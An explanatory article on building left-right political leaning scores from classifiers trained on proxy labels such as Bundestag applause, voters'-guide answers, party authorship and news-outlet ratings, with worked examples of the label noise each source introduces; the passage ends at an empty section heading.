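# Measuring the political leaning of text with classifiers trained on proxy labels

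## What a political leaning score is and why its labels are borrowed

A political leaning score is a number that places a text on a scale from left to right. Researchers use such scores to compare newspapers, to follow parties over time and to sort collections of speeches or posts too large for anyone to read. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (Schneider, Steuber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a German sentence in favor of good nurseries, all-day schools and flexible work, which begins "Family policy should enable freedom of choice". The researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes, to arrive at a score of −0.332 for this sentence.

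Their scale runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), so the sentence lies about a third of the way from the middle to the left end. Political leaning here means the position a careful reader would find in the text itself. The score is not a probability, and it does not measure whether the text is fair or true. Definitions of the middle differ. Schneider and colleagues put the FDP, an economically liberal party, at 0. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of how language models rate texts on different scales, uses a prompt that reserves the midpoint for news texts whose evidence of leaning is absent, balanced, mixed or unclear. A 0 from the German classifier therefore places a text near the FDP, while a 0 from that prompt may only mean that the text shows no leaning.

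### Leaning, topic, stance and party

Schneider and colleagues expected a negative score because the sentence deals with social benefits. Inferring leaning from the topic is shaky here, since conservatives write about nurseries too, and the most probable party for the sentence was in fact the FDP, at 0.45. A text can also be about politics without leaning left or right. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, give Wikipedia articles on political subjects as an example. The prompt in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* tells the model not to infer leaning "from topic alone". The word "alone" matters because parties choose different things to talk about, so topic is some evidence of leaning.

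Stance is a position for or against one particular target, such as a person, a bill or a claim. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) distinguishes it from ideology, which is coherent across many targets and fairly stable. One dataset in the survey *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) has 21,574 tweets labeled for their stance toward Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Bernie Sanders. A tweet against Biden could come from a Trump supporter or from a Sanders supporter who finds Biden too timid, so people with opposite leanings can share the same stance.

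An author's party describes the author rather than the text. Members of the same party disagree with each other, and they also write condolences and procedural motions, which may reveal little about their politics. Datasets still often use party as a stand-in for leaning. *Automating Political Bias Prediction* (Biessmann, 2016) does so openly, using the party of each speaker in the German parliament, the Bundestag, "as a proxy for political bias". *A Better Wordscores*, by Perry and Benoit, instead studies the positions behind the speeches of 55 Irish legislators in a 1991 confidence vote, where each legislator's side was already on record.

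### How a language model becomes a classifier

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned the regularities of a language from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller set of labelled texts. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, did this with sentences from party manifestos, the programmes that parties publish before elections. Each sentence had one of three labels, Left, Right or Other, derived from human coders' work.

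The network turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning. A small extra network on top, the classification head, turns the vector into one raw value $z$ for each class. The softmax function then converts the raw values into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the raw values for Left, Right and Other are 2, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. Training compares them with the label using a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled class. The loss is 0.31 if the label is Left and 1.81 if it is Right. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of sentences. Golub and Padó went through their training data, about a million sentences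 from 1,005 manifestos, up to five times.

Schneider and colleagues used a variant called a multilabel classifier, which gives each class its own yes-or-no probability. Several parties can agree with the same statement, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. For the family-policy sentence, the six party probabilities add up to 1.11.

The model learns to predict whatever labels it is given, using any features of the text that help. Nothing in this arithmetic refers to left or right, so the choice of labels matters a great deal.

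Accuracy, the simplest measure of success, is the share of texts for which the predicted class matches the label. It overstates a classifier's performance when one class is much larger than the rest. In *Multilingual estimation of political-party positioning*, Nikolaev, Ceron and Padó (2023) tested the effect of guessing Other for every manifesto sentence. Accuracy was 0.59 to 0.63, depending on the test set, while the F1 score was only 0.44 to 0.49.

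The F1 score combines precision, the share of the classifier's finds that are correct, with recall, the share of the true cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In Biessmann's test on speeches from the 17th Bundestag, 62% of the speeches that the classifier assigned to the Christian Democrats were theirs (precision), and it found 81% of all Christian Democrat speeches (recall), for an F1 of 0.70. For the FDP, precision was higher, at 0.70, but recall was 0.37, so F1 fell to 0.49. With several classes, a single overall F1 is an average of the scores for each class. Nikolaev and colleagues weighted each class by its size. Macro-F1 weights all classes equally, and guessing Other every time would score only about 0.25 on it. F1 scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers averaged them the same way.

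Mean absolute error (MAE) measures the error in the finished score. If a survey of readers puts a newspaper at 0.4 and its articles average 0.3, the error is 0.1. The MAE is the average size of these errors over all newspapers, regardless of direction. It also needs to be compared with a baseline, because when most newspapers sit near the middle, giving every one of them a 0 already produces a small MAE.

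### Why hand labels are scarce

A hand label comes from a person who has read the text and judged its leaning. The best-known collection of hand-coded political texts comes from the Manifesto Project, which covers more than 1,000 parties in over 50 countries since 1945. Its coders divide each manifesto into statements and assign each statement to a policy category, such as expansion of social services or free enterprise. From these codes the project computes RILE, its right–left scale, by subtracting the share of left-wing statements from the share of right-wing ones. Volkens, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)*, counted 4,456 manifestos from 738 elections.

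In the other main standard, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, specialists rate where Europe's parties stand. Because they rate parties rather than texts, a text's score can only be borrowed from a party. For example, the tutorial for quanteda, a software package for text analysis, assigns the average expert placements from the 2014 survey to the 2013 manifestos of five German parties.

Both standards take a lot of skilled labour. In *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003) noted that the manifesto coding had been running since 1979 and had covered 2,347 documents by the turn of the millennium, at such expense that no other team had been willing to check or repeat it. A single large newspaper publishes far more texts than that, and Biessmann likewise notes that there are too few experts to examine all news sources.

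Experts also disagree. Laver and colleagues report that when the Manifesto Project compared 39 thoroughly trained coders with an official coding of one standard text, the average correlation was 0.72 and the lowest was 0.34. Golub and Padó calculated from a later reliability study of about 1,700 English text units that two human coders who sort statements into Right, Left and Other agree at a macro-F1 of 0.66. Their best model for manifesto positions also reached 0.66. The samples differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a classifier cannot score much higher against labels of this quality. A much higher score might mean that the model had learned one coder's habits.

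Hand labels also become outdated, and someone then has to pay readers to label the text again. Laver and colleagues accept that word use shifts even between two elections, and Schneider and colleagues expect that what looks slightly left or right today may soon count as liberal.

A proxy label comes from a fact already on record, such as the author's party, the applause a speech received or the newspaper that printed an article, rather than from a reader's judgment of the text. Of the 12 English-language datasets that Volf and Simko gathered, eight have proxy labels, taken from a party, an author or the rating of a whole outlet. Two more have ratings of individual articles, and in the remaining two, the language model GPT-4 generated both the texts and their labels on request.

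Training a classifier on proxy labels assumes that the recorded fact usually agrees with what a careful reader would say. The share of texts where the two disagree is the label noise. A moderate amount of random noise does little harm. Nikolaev and colleagues argue this about sentence labels in general, because mistakes toward the left and toward the right roughly cancel out over a whole manifesto. Noise that follows a pattern can do more harm because it doesn't cancel out. Biessmann cites work by Hirst and colleagues on parliamentary speeches, where the classifier relied on the language of attack and defence rather than on ideological vocabulary. Such a model has learned to tell government from opposition, and training it on more speeches of the same kind will only reinforce this.

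### Scoring texts by counting words

Borrowed labels are older than language models. Laver and colleagues built Wordscores, their 2003 method, on reference texts, whose positions the analyst takes as known, and "virgin" texts, whose positions the analyst wants. Suppose the word "choice" occurs 10 times per 10,000 words in reference text A and 30 times in reference text B. Someone who reads "choice" and knows nothing else has a 0.25 chance of reading A and a 0.75 chance of reading B. If A stands at −1 and B at +1, the word's score is

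$$0.25 \times (-1) + 0.75 \times (+1) = +0.5$$

A new text's score is the average score of its words, weighted by how often each occurs. To place the 1997 British manifestos, Laver and colleagues scored 5,299 words from the three main parties' 1992 manifestos. They took the positions of the 1992 manifestos from expert surveys of the parties, so those positions are effectively proxy labels.

Laver and colleagues described two problems that remain. The first is that common words appear in nearly every text and get scores near the average, so raw text scores bunch together and the method has to stretch them back to a usable spread. More than twenty years later, Golub and Padó's neural models similarly give manifestos scores that have the correct sign but are too close to zero. The second problem is that the reference texts may not match the new ones. Laver and colleagues warn against using manifestos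 to score speeches, even though both are political, because their vocabularies differ. Researchers now call a test on the same kind of text as the training data in-domain, and a test on another kind out-of-domain.

*A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts* (Slapin and Proksch, 2008) presents Wordfish, a method that needs no reference texts. Wordfish models the number of times a word occurs in a document as a random count. The expected count depends on the document's length, the word's general frequency, and the product of two unknowns: the document's position and the word's sensitivity to position. A computer finds the values that fit the counts best. Slapin and Proksch used Wordfish to trace the positions of German parties from 1990 to 2005. Because the method uses no labels, the analyst must work out afterwards what the dimension means. In speeches from the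 European Parliament, Wordfish positions seemed to follow views on European integration more closely than left-right positions.

In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro applied borrowed labels to newspapers. They searched the 2005 Congressional Record for phrases that one party used far more than the other, and identified 1,000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* Republicans had said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats had said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then measured how closely the news pages of 433 daily newspapers resembled each party's speech. The slant scores also depended on how constituents voted, because the main measure of a Congress member's ideology was George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's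 constituency.

The index agreed with readers' views of several large papers, but it placed the *Chicago Defender* more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. This was largely because the *Defender* often printed "African American", a phrase that strongly predicts liberal ideology in Congress. The phrase names a subject, but the index counted it as evidence of a political position. Gentzkow and Shapiro left the newspaper out.

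### What a single axis leaves out

Political scientists broadly agree that one axis cannot capture everything parties disagree about, and they usually use at least two. An economic axis covers taxes, public spending and the role of the state. A cultural axis, known as GAL-TAN, runs from Green-Alternative-Liberal to Traditional-Authoritarian-Nationalist. In Golub and Padó's manifesto data, the two axes have a correlation of 0.48, with left-wing economic positions tending to go with GAL positions. Part of that correlation may come from the measure itself, because Golub and Padó treat RILE as mainly economic even though its right-wing categories include traditional morality and law and order, which sound at least as cultural.

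A correlation of 0.48 allows many exceptions. A text that demands higher pensions and less immigration is left on one axis and right on the other, and a single score may put it in the middle, next to a centrist text. Schneider and colleagues encountered this problem with the parties at the two ends of their scale, Die Linke on the left and the AfD on the right. The AfD's positions correlate at −0.34 with those of the Social Democrats but at only −0.18 with those of Die Linke, although the scale places Die Linke furthest from the AfD. Both parties object to arming a country under attack, Die Linke out of pacifism and the AfD out of nationalism. Both were also in opposition and criticised the same governments, and the correlations alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

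Golub and Padó's best models ranked manifestos almost as well on the cultural axis (rank correlation 0.84) as on RILE (0.88), so a second score is feasible. Most computational work still predicts one scale, usually RILE, and readers should remember which disagreements that score combines.

### The steps in order

The builder of a score first chooses the labels, which determine what the model can learn. A separate classifier, the politicalness filter, then removes texts that are not about politics, because the model would give a score even to a recipe, which has no leaning. Next, the builder fine-tunes the language model on the labelled texts and converts its class probabilities into a single number on the left–right scale. The builder then validates the score on texts from outside the training data and against an independent standard, such as reference outlets, which are newspapers whose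 leaning other people have already rated. Finally, the builder scores texts of unknown leaning. Schneider and colleagues recommend applying the score to large collections, such as a newspaper's whole output, where one wrongly scored article has little effect on the average.

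## Taking labels from parties and parliaments

Records from parties and parliaments can supply three kinds of proxy label. Suppose a Social Democratic minister speaks in the Bundestag in favor of a higher minimum wage. The minutes give the speaker's party, so the authorship label is "Social Democrats". They also list who clapped, so the reaction label might be "Social Democrats, Greens and Die Linke". If the parties have answered a questionnaire about raising the minimum wage, the declared-position label lists every party that said yes.

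An authorship label means only that a member of the party gave the speech. It is almost always correct, and every speech has one. But it names a single party, so when two parties agree about the minimum wage, their speeches on it get different labels for the same content. A classifier can then tell them apart only by style, emphasis or the names they mention. A reaction label means that members of a party clapped or heckled during the speech. A declared-position label means that the party has officially said it agrees. Both kinds of label can link several parties to one text, which suits the multilabel classifier of Schneider and colleagues. They trained it on reactions and declared positions, and used authorship only to test it on politicians' tweets.

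### The six parties

The classifier covers the six parties that sat in the Bundestag throughout the data period. The governing parties changed in December 2021, when a coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP under Olaf Scholz replaced Angela Merkel's coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD.

| Party | Outlook | Until December 2021 | From December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | Socialist, defends welfare benefits, opposes arms deliveries | Opposition | Opposition |
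| Greens | Environmentalist, left of center | Opposition | Government |
| SPD | Social Democrats, center-left, stresses workers' rights | Government | Government |
| FDP | Economically liberal, favors business and low taxes | Opposition | Government |
| CDU/CSU | Christian Democrats, conservative, stresses competitiveness and security | Government | Opposition |
| AfD | Nationalist right, opposes immigration and the euro | Opposition | Opposition |

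### Labels from applause and heckling

Stenographers write down every plenary debate of the Bundestag, and the parliament publishes the minutes. The stenographers include each speaker's name and party. They also note every interruption, such as applause, hissing, an interjection or a question, and which party it came from. A typical note might read "Applause from the SPD and the Greens".

Schneider and colleagues collected the minutes from October 2017 to September 2024, which contain 34,174 speeches. They discarded speeches with no recorded interruption and extracted each party's sentiment, favorable or unfavorable, from the notes in the rest. This gave them 32,246 statements, each with a list of approving and rejecting parties. They kept only the approvals for training, so the training data don't distinguish a party that heckled a speech from one that stayed silent.

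This method doesn't require anyone to judge the texts, and Schneider and colleagues write that it aligns the classifier with the German spectrum "without introducing the author's bias". It keeps the researchers' own opinions out of the labels, but members of parliament aren't neutral coders either. They clap for a retiring colleague or out of loyalty to a coalition partner, and they may applaud one passage of a speech and heckle the next. There are almost as many statements as speeches, so one set of marks probably has to cover a whole speech in most cases.

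*Applause and interjections as tools of party competition*, which covers 70 years of Bundestag debates, argues that these reactions can be used to measure agreement and disagreement, alongside expert surveys and text analysis. Diener, a researcher at the University of Mannheim, modeled interruptions in the Bundestag from 2017 to 2021 and found that they depended partly on government–opposition dynamics and partly on shared expertise. Members tended to interrupt colleagues who worked on the same topics. The absence of a heckle may therefore mean only that nobody who knew the subject was listening. Schneider and colleagues probably avoided some of this noise by leaving out the rejections, but they also lost the clearest evidence of what a party opposes.

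### Labels from a voters' guide

Their other source is the Wahl-O-Mat, an online guide that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education releases before federal and state elections. Users agree or disagree with a series of statements, or stay neutral, and see which parties gave similar answers. The agency asks the parties for their official positions in advance.

Schneider and colleagues used 1,751 different statements from elections between 1998 and 2021. The data included the parties' answers, coded as 1 for approval, 0 for neutral and −1 for rejection. Die Linke, the Greens and the SPD approved of bringing back a wealth tax and introducing a minimum wage, while the FDP, the CDU/CSU and the AfD rejected both. Every party except the AfD approved of keeping the euro, so that statement helps a classifier recognize the AfD but not distinguish between the other five.

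Each party answers the same question, so researchers don't have to infer its position from audible reactions in the chamber, and it makes no difference who is speaking. Hagemann and colleagues use the same answers in *Positioning Political Parties in German National and Regional Elections*, which covers elections from 2013 to 2026. But parties write these answers for voters a few weeks before an election, and a governing party will hesitate to reject its own policies.

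An older model, *GermanPolitical-Gelectra-base* (2022), was trained on Wahl-O-Mat answers and election manifestos, with the party's name as part of the input. Given "CDU/CSU" and the sentence "coal-fired power plants should be banned", it predicts whether the party would want the ban. This design lets the model learn from a party's rejections as well as its approvals. However, a user has to run the model once for every party to find out which parties would agree with a new text.

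### Rewriting each text in five registers

Wahl-O-Mat statements are single sentences in official language, and Bundestag speeches have their own stock phrases. A classifier trained only on these might fail on ordinary political writing. Schneider and colleagues therefore had Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, summarize each text five times, in the words of a child, a teenager, an adult and an eloquent person, and as a social media post. Each summary kept the original's party labels.

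The different versions of the wealth tax statement add claims that the original doesn't make. The original says only that a tax on people with large fortunes is to return. In the child's version, people who have a lot of money will have to give part of it to the government, which can then buy important things for everyone. The adult version describes the tax as "currently under discussion" and adds that it is meant to reduce social inequality. The tweet claims that a wealth tax would stimulate the economy by promoting consumption and investment.

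These statements no longer mean quite the same thing. A conservative could agree that the tax is under discussion, and a Social Democrat could want the tax without believing that it stimulates the economy. The parties never responded to either claim, but both texts keep the labels from the original, and each such mismatch adds label noise.

Schneider and colleagues checked the rewrites with another language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns a text into a vector. They measured the cosine similarity between each rewrite and its original, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.74, and 95% of all rewrites scored above 0.54. The teenage versions were closest to the originals, at 0.78. The researchers concluded from these scores that the rewriting had introduced no fundamental bias.

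The test does not fully support that conclusion. Cosine similarity shows mainly whether two texts cover similar topics, and a sentence and its opposite can score as similar because they share most of their words. It also doesn't show in which direction two texts differ. Llama might write a strong case for a wealth tax and a weak one for a limit on immigration, and the average similarity could be the same for both. A better test would have readers judge a sample of left-wing and right-wing rewrites without seeing the labels. The check covered only the Wahl-O-Mat statements, because speeches contain greetings and other material that a good summary should drop.

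Speeches make up most of the data. Schneider and colleagues report 449,209 Bundestag texts and 87,210 Wahl-O-Mat texts after the rewriting, or about five to one. The exact size of the training set is uncertain, because the total they report is about 34,000 higher than the sum of these two counts. Both counts are also higher than the method they describe would produce. One original and five rewrites each would give about 193,000 Bundestag texts and 10,500 Wahl-O-Mat texts.

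Anyone who copies the method should keep all versions of a text together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test data will include rewrites of speeches the model was trained on, and the model will appear to perform better than it does.

### A change of government in Canada

Researchers have more experience with authorship labels, which are the easiest to collect. A speaker's party also reveals a great deal about their stance. In *Language Models Learn Metadata*, Cao and Drinkall (2024) found that a simple baseline using only party membership detected speakers' stances in parliamentary debates better than the best existing systems. A text classifier can therefore do well on such tasks by recognizing the party, even if it learns nothing about the speaker's views.

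In *Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?*, Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2010) investigated what such a classifier picks up. They first used debates from the 36th Canadian Parliament between 1997 and 2000, when the Liberals governed and the conservative parties were in opposition. They combined each member's speeches into one document so that no speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. They then trained a support-vector machine, a classifier that finds the best boundary between two groups, to tell liberals from conservatives by the words they used.

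Within that parliament, the classifier was 96.9% accurate on the English text of question period, when members question ministers. But the words behind this result made the researchers suspect that it had separated answers from questions. Typical liberal words were "hon" and "member", because ministers address a questioner as "the hon. member", and a typical conservative word was "why".

Hirst and colleagues then turned to the 39th Parliament, from 2006 to 2008, when the Conservatives governed under Stephen Harper and the Liberals were the opposition. If the classifier had learned ideology, it should still have beaten a simple guess after the change of government, even with new topics on the agenda. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the English texts, with common words left in.

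| Trained on | Tested on | Question period | Debates | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36th | 36th | 96.9 | 83.3 | 65.5 |
| 39th | 39th | 88.3 | 72.3 | 55.8 |
| 36th | 39th | 43.3 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| 39th | 36th | 34.5 | 36.2 | 65.5 |

In a later summary, Hirst (2014) calls the results across parliaments "systematically wrong answers", which suggests that the classifier mistook each party for the other. The accuracy figures alone do not prove this. A classifier that assigned every member to the larger group in its training data would have scored 44.2% on the 39th Parliament and 34.5% on the 36th, almost exactly the results in the table. The classifier may therefore have defaulted to the larger group because the new text had no features it could recognize. Either way, it had learned almost nothing about liberal or conservative views that still helped after the change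 of government.

Other tests by Hirst and colleagues give more direct evidence that the government and opposition roles mattered. Four of the ten words most typical of liberals in question period in the 36th Parliament were typical of conservatives in the 39th. One was "we", which ministers use when they speak for the government. "Prime", as in "prime minister", moved the other way. The researchers also added the left-wing opposition parties to the conservative opposition in the 36th Parliament. This should have confused a classifier that relied on ideology, but accuracy in question period fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. In the 39th Parliament, where the left-wing parties were added to the Liberals, it fell further, from 88.3% to 78.2%.

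Tone alone separated the parties fairly well. Hirst and colleagues reduced each member's speeches to one number, the share of words for positive emotions minus the share for negative ones. Using only this number, a classifier identified the party of 81.0% of members in question period in the 36th Parliament, compared with 60.5% for always guessing the larger group. Positive words were typical of the Liberals while they governed and of the Conservatives after they took power.

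After the researchers removed the 500 most common words, some ideology did appear in the vocabulary. The liberal words included "housing" and "violence" and the conservative words "taxpayer" and "dollar", alongside government words such as "progress" and opposition words such as "resign". The researchers also trained a classifier on both parliaments together, so that each side appeared in both government and opposition. For members who sat in only one of the two parliaments, its accuracy in question period was 81.7%, compared with 51.9% for guessing. For members who sat in both, it was only 66.9%, compared with 64.0% for guessing. Mixing the roles seems to help, though some of the gain may come from names and topics specific to one parliament.

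The European Parliament is a useful comparison because it has no government and opposition in the usual sense. Hirst reports that the team could distinguish left-wing from right-wing speakers there with fairly high accuracy. The words that distinguished them were also more political, with "unions", "equality" and "gender" on the left and "subsidiarity", "competitiveness" and "Christian" on the right.

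All of these experiments used word counts. A modern language model also uses word order and context, so it could in principle distinguish an attack on a minister from a left-wing argument. But training reinforces whatever predicts the label, so if attacking or defending the government predicts the party, a better model may just recognize attacks and defenses more reliably. The rewriting by Llama might help a little, since a summary in a child's words will drop "the honorable member", but it will still include any attack on the government.

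### Government and opposition in German and Austrian speeches

In 2016, Biessmann tested authorship labels on Bundestag speeches, using 22,784 from the 17th Bundestag (2009 to 2013) and 11,317 from the 18th, up to March 2016. The classifier used counts of words and short word sequences. For the 17th Bundestag, the average F1 over five parties was 0.62 on speeches left out of training, but only 0.30 on sentences from the same parties' manifestos. Half of these sentences had 12 words or fewer. When Biessmann joined them into longer texts, one for each party and topic, F1 rose to 0.86, although this test had only 36 texts.

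In the same test for the 18th Bundestag, the classifier recognized none of the eight Green texts. It assigned four to the CDU/CSU and four to the SPD, the two governing parties at the time. Biessmann attributes this to the governing parties having taken over Green policies, such as the move away from nuclear power. The classifier may also have responded to tone. A manifesto consists largely of promises, so even an opposition party's manifesto may resemble a minister's speech more than an opposition speech attacking the government. Tone cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier recognized seven of the eight texts from Die Linke, which was also in opposition.

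Biessmann also trained a classifier to separate government from opposition, and it was right for 85% of the speeches in the 17th Bundestag. This figure alone doesn't prove much, because each party has only one role during a term, so a classifier that recognizes the parties will also get the roles right. The change between the 17th and 18th Bundestags is more informative, because the SPD moved from opposition into government and the average sentiment of its speeches went from negative to positive. Across the parties, sentiment and government membership had a correlation of 0.84 in the 17th Bundestag and 0.98 in the 18th, but these figures are very rough because they cover only five parties and then four. In *Analyzing German Parliamentary Speeches*, Pätz and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded from about 28,000 more recent speeches that governing responsibilities shape what parties say,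 alongside ideology.

In Austria the effect extends to relations between parties. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) tracks the errors party classifiers made on speeches from 1996 to 2018. Governing parties came to resemble their coalition partners, and opposition parties moved away from the government. The Greens, for example, were closer to the Social Democrats when both were in opposition than when the Social Democrats governed.

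Some of this reflects real changes in position. A coalition agreement commits its parties to common policies, so their speeches may move closer together in ways a careful reader would also notice. The label is wrong only when the tone or the applause changes without a change in position.

*Augmented Political Leaning Detection* (Jakob, Wenzel and colleagues, 2024) used parliamentary speeches to help classify news articles. Journalists are in neither government nor opposition, but a classifier trained this way could give an article that criticises a minister the leaning of whichever parties were in opposition when the speeches were made.

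### Applause compared with declared positions

With reaction labels, a party's role in government or opposition can affect the label as well as the text. An authorship label stays the same after a change of government, but an identical speech may draw applause from different parties. In the Bundestag reactions, the AfD's correlations are more strongly negative with the Greens (−0.32) and the SPD (−0.34) than with Die Linke (−0.18). Schneider and colleagues offer the parties' roles as one explanation. Their other explanation is that the AfD and Die Linke really do reject some of the same policies.

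The Wahl-O-Mat answers help to decide between these explanations, because the same parties declared their positions there without applause. The change of government in December 2021 also helps. Some pairs of parties were on the same side of the chamber throughout the period of the speeches, and others were always on opposite sides. The table compares their correlations in the two sources. The values come from a figure by Schneider and colleagues, and those for the reactions differ slightly from the ones in their text. A value of 1 would mean that two parties always agree.

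| Pair | Roles, October 2017 to September 2024 | Declared positions | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDP and Greens | Always the same | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| AfD and Die Linke | Always the same | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| FDP and CDU/CSU | Always opposite | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| SPD and Die Linke | Always opposite | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SPD and AfD | Always opposite | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Greens and CDU/CSU | Always opposite | −0.18 | −0.16 |

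Both pairs of parties that shared a role look more alike in their reactions than in their declared positions. Three of the four pairs with opposite roles look less alike in their reactions, and the fourth looks about the same on both measures. The pattern is clearest for the FDP, whose declared positions are closest to those of the CDU/CSU but whose applause aligned with that of the Greens and the SPD, parties it had joined in opposition or government.

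Government and opposition roles don't explain all the differences between the two sources. The AfD's correlation with the CDU/CSU is 0.16 in the declared positions and −0.09 in the reactions, although the two were in opposition together after 2021. Members of other parties may refuse to applaud AfD speakers whatever they say. The two sources also cover different years and topics. The Wahl-O-Mat statements end in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by the 2025 election the parties at both ends of the scale rejected further military support for Ukraine. Some of the apparent closeness between the AfD and Die Linke could therefore reflect real agreement that the older statements don't cover.

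Schneider and colleagues also calculated how well the two sources agree for each party. For the FDP, for example, they compared the list of its correlations with the parties in the Wahl-O-Mat answers to the corresponding list from the Bundestag. The resulting agreement ranges from 0.73 for the FDP to 0.94 for the AfD. These figures can be reproduced from the published correlations only if each list includes the party's correlation with itself, which is always 1. Including it raises the agreement for most parties. The right-hand column of the table shows the agreement without it.

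| Party | Agreement as published | Agreement without the self-correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| SPD | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Greens | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| AfD | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| CDU/CSU | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| FDP | 0.73 | −0.13 |

Each recalculated figure rests on only five pairs of numbers, so small differences between parties mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large. Applause and declared positions largely agree on how close Die Linke, the SPD and the Greens each are to the other parties. They do not agree for the CDU/CSU and the FDP, two of the parties that moved between government and opposition in 2021.

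Declared positions therefore avoid much of the problem. The state elections in the Wahl-O-Mat also help, because coalitions differ from state to state. Die Linke, for example, has governed in Thuringia and Berlin. But there are five Bundestag texts for every Wahl-O-Mat text, so the reactions will dominate training unless the builder gives the declared positions more weight.

A builder can also record government and opposition roles separately from ideology. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) presents speeches from 29 parliaments, with each speech labelled as left or right and as government or opposition. Erjavec, Morkevičius and Kopp (2025), in *Multilingual Ideology and Power Identification in Parliamentary Debates*, added populism as a third label to predict and noted that hardly any computational studies had dealt with power roles. With both ideology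 and role labels, a builder can check whether left-wing parties in government get scores further to the right than left-wing parties in opposition.

The Canadian test could also be repeated on the German data by training on speeches from before December 2021 and testing on later ones. This would work for the Greens, the FDP and the CDU/CSU. Older minutes could be used to add the SPD, which was in opposition from 2009 to 2013. The test is not possible for Die Linke and the AfD, the parties at the two ends of the scale, because neither has ever been part of a federal government.

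## Taking labels from news outlets and social media accounts

Researchers often want to score news articles and social media posts, which have no record of parliamentary applause to use as a label. For news, the usual proxy label is the leaning of the outlet. A researcher looks up a newspaper in a published list of ratings, downloads its articles and gives each one the newspaper's label. Computer scientists call this distant supervision, because the label comes from a judgment about something other than the text.

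The method costs little and produces very large datasets. *HearHere* (2024), which describes a website meant to counter echo chambers, labels 719,256 political news articles in five classes this way. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) has ratings for 2,600 outlets, each of which may publish thousands of articles a year.

The label also goes to everything else the outlet prints, including match reports, recipes and guest columns by political opponents. Volf and Simko saw a sign of this when they tested existing filters for political text. The best filter did very well on every dataset except a web crawl of news articles, which they had counted as entirely political because every article had a leaning label. The filter may have been right about many of the articles it rejected.

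### How outlets get their ratings

Researchers mostly use ratings from two American organizations, AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check. AllSides, a company, sorts outlets into left, lean left, center, lean right and right. According to *HearHere*, experts first label the outlet, then people with different political views rate it in user studies, and finally people who took no part in those studies vote on the result. *HearHere* kept only outlets that scored at least 7 out of 8 in the vote. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) says that AllSides bases its ratings on editorial reviews, third-party analysis, independent reviews, community feedback and blind surveys, in which people rate articles without knowing who published them.

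Media Bias/Fact Check is a website that Dave Van Zandt founded in 2015. Its reviewers read at least ten headlines and five stories from an outlet. According to the overview *MEDIA BIAS ASSESSORS*, they then give the outlet 0 to 10 points for bias in each of four categories: wording and headlines, factual accuracy and sourcing, choice of stories, and political affiliation. The outlet's score is the average of the four, together with the direction of the bias. Readers can also vote on the rating, and the reviewers look again if the votes differ greatly from the score.

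This average mixes leaning with reliability. An outlet with 4 points each for wording, story choice and affiliation scores 3 if its sourcing is perfect and 5.5 if its sourcing is as bad as possible. Careless reporting can therefore move an outlet away from the center without any change in its politics. The ratings also follow the American political spectrum, so a German newspaper's rating may not match its position among German parties.

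Some of the most partisan outlets have no left–right label because Media Bias/Fact Check files them under other headings. *Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020) found 1,722 outlets with a clear label and labeled another 468 by hand, using the political bias mentioned in the site's descriptions. These 468 included Breitbart and many others with an extreme bias. A dataset built only from the explicit labels will omit them.

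Other ratings are based on the politics of the people who share an outlet's stories. *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (2018) describes a study by Bakshy and colleagues that looked at which outlets' stories over 10 million Facebook users with self-declared politics shared. DomainDemo, a dataset used in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), uses shares by more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts its creators matched to voter registration records. It rates over 129,000 websites from −1 (shared mostly by Democrats) to +1 (shared mostly by Republicans).

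Audience ratings can cover far more outlets than reviewers could read, but they measure who reads or shares an outlet. A local paper in a conservative county will have conservative readers even if its reporting is neutral. The samples can also be small. For *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a dataset of Dutch news, researchers scored newspapers by the leanings of 3,610 readers, only 55 of whom read the regional paper de Stentor. They then labelled all 52,873 articles from de Volkskrant, Trouw and Het Parool as partisan, and all articles from the other papers as non-partisan.

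### Do articles share their outlet's leaning?

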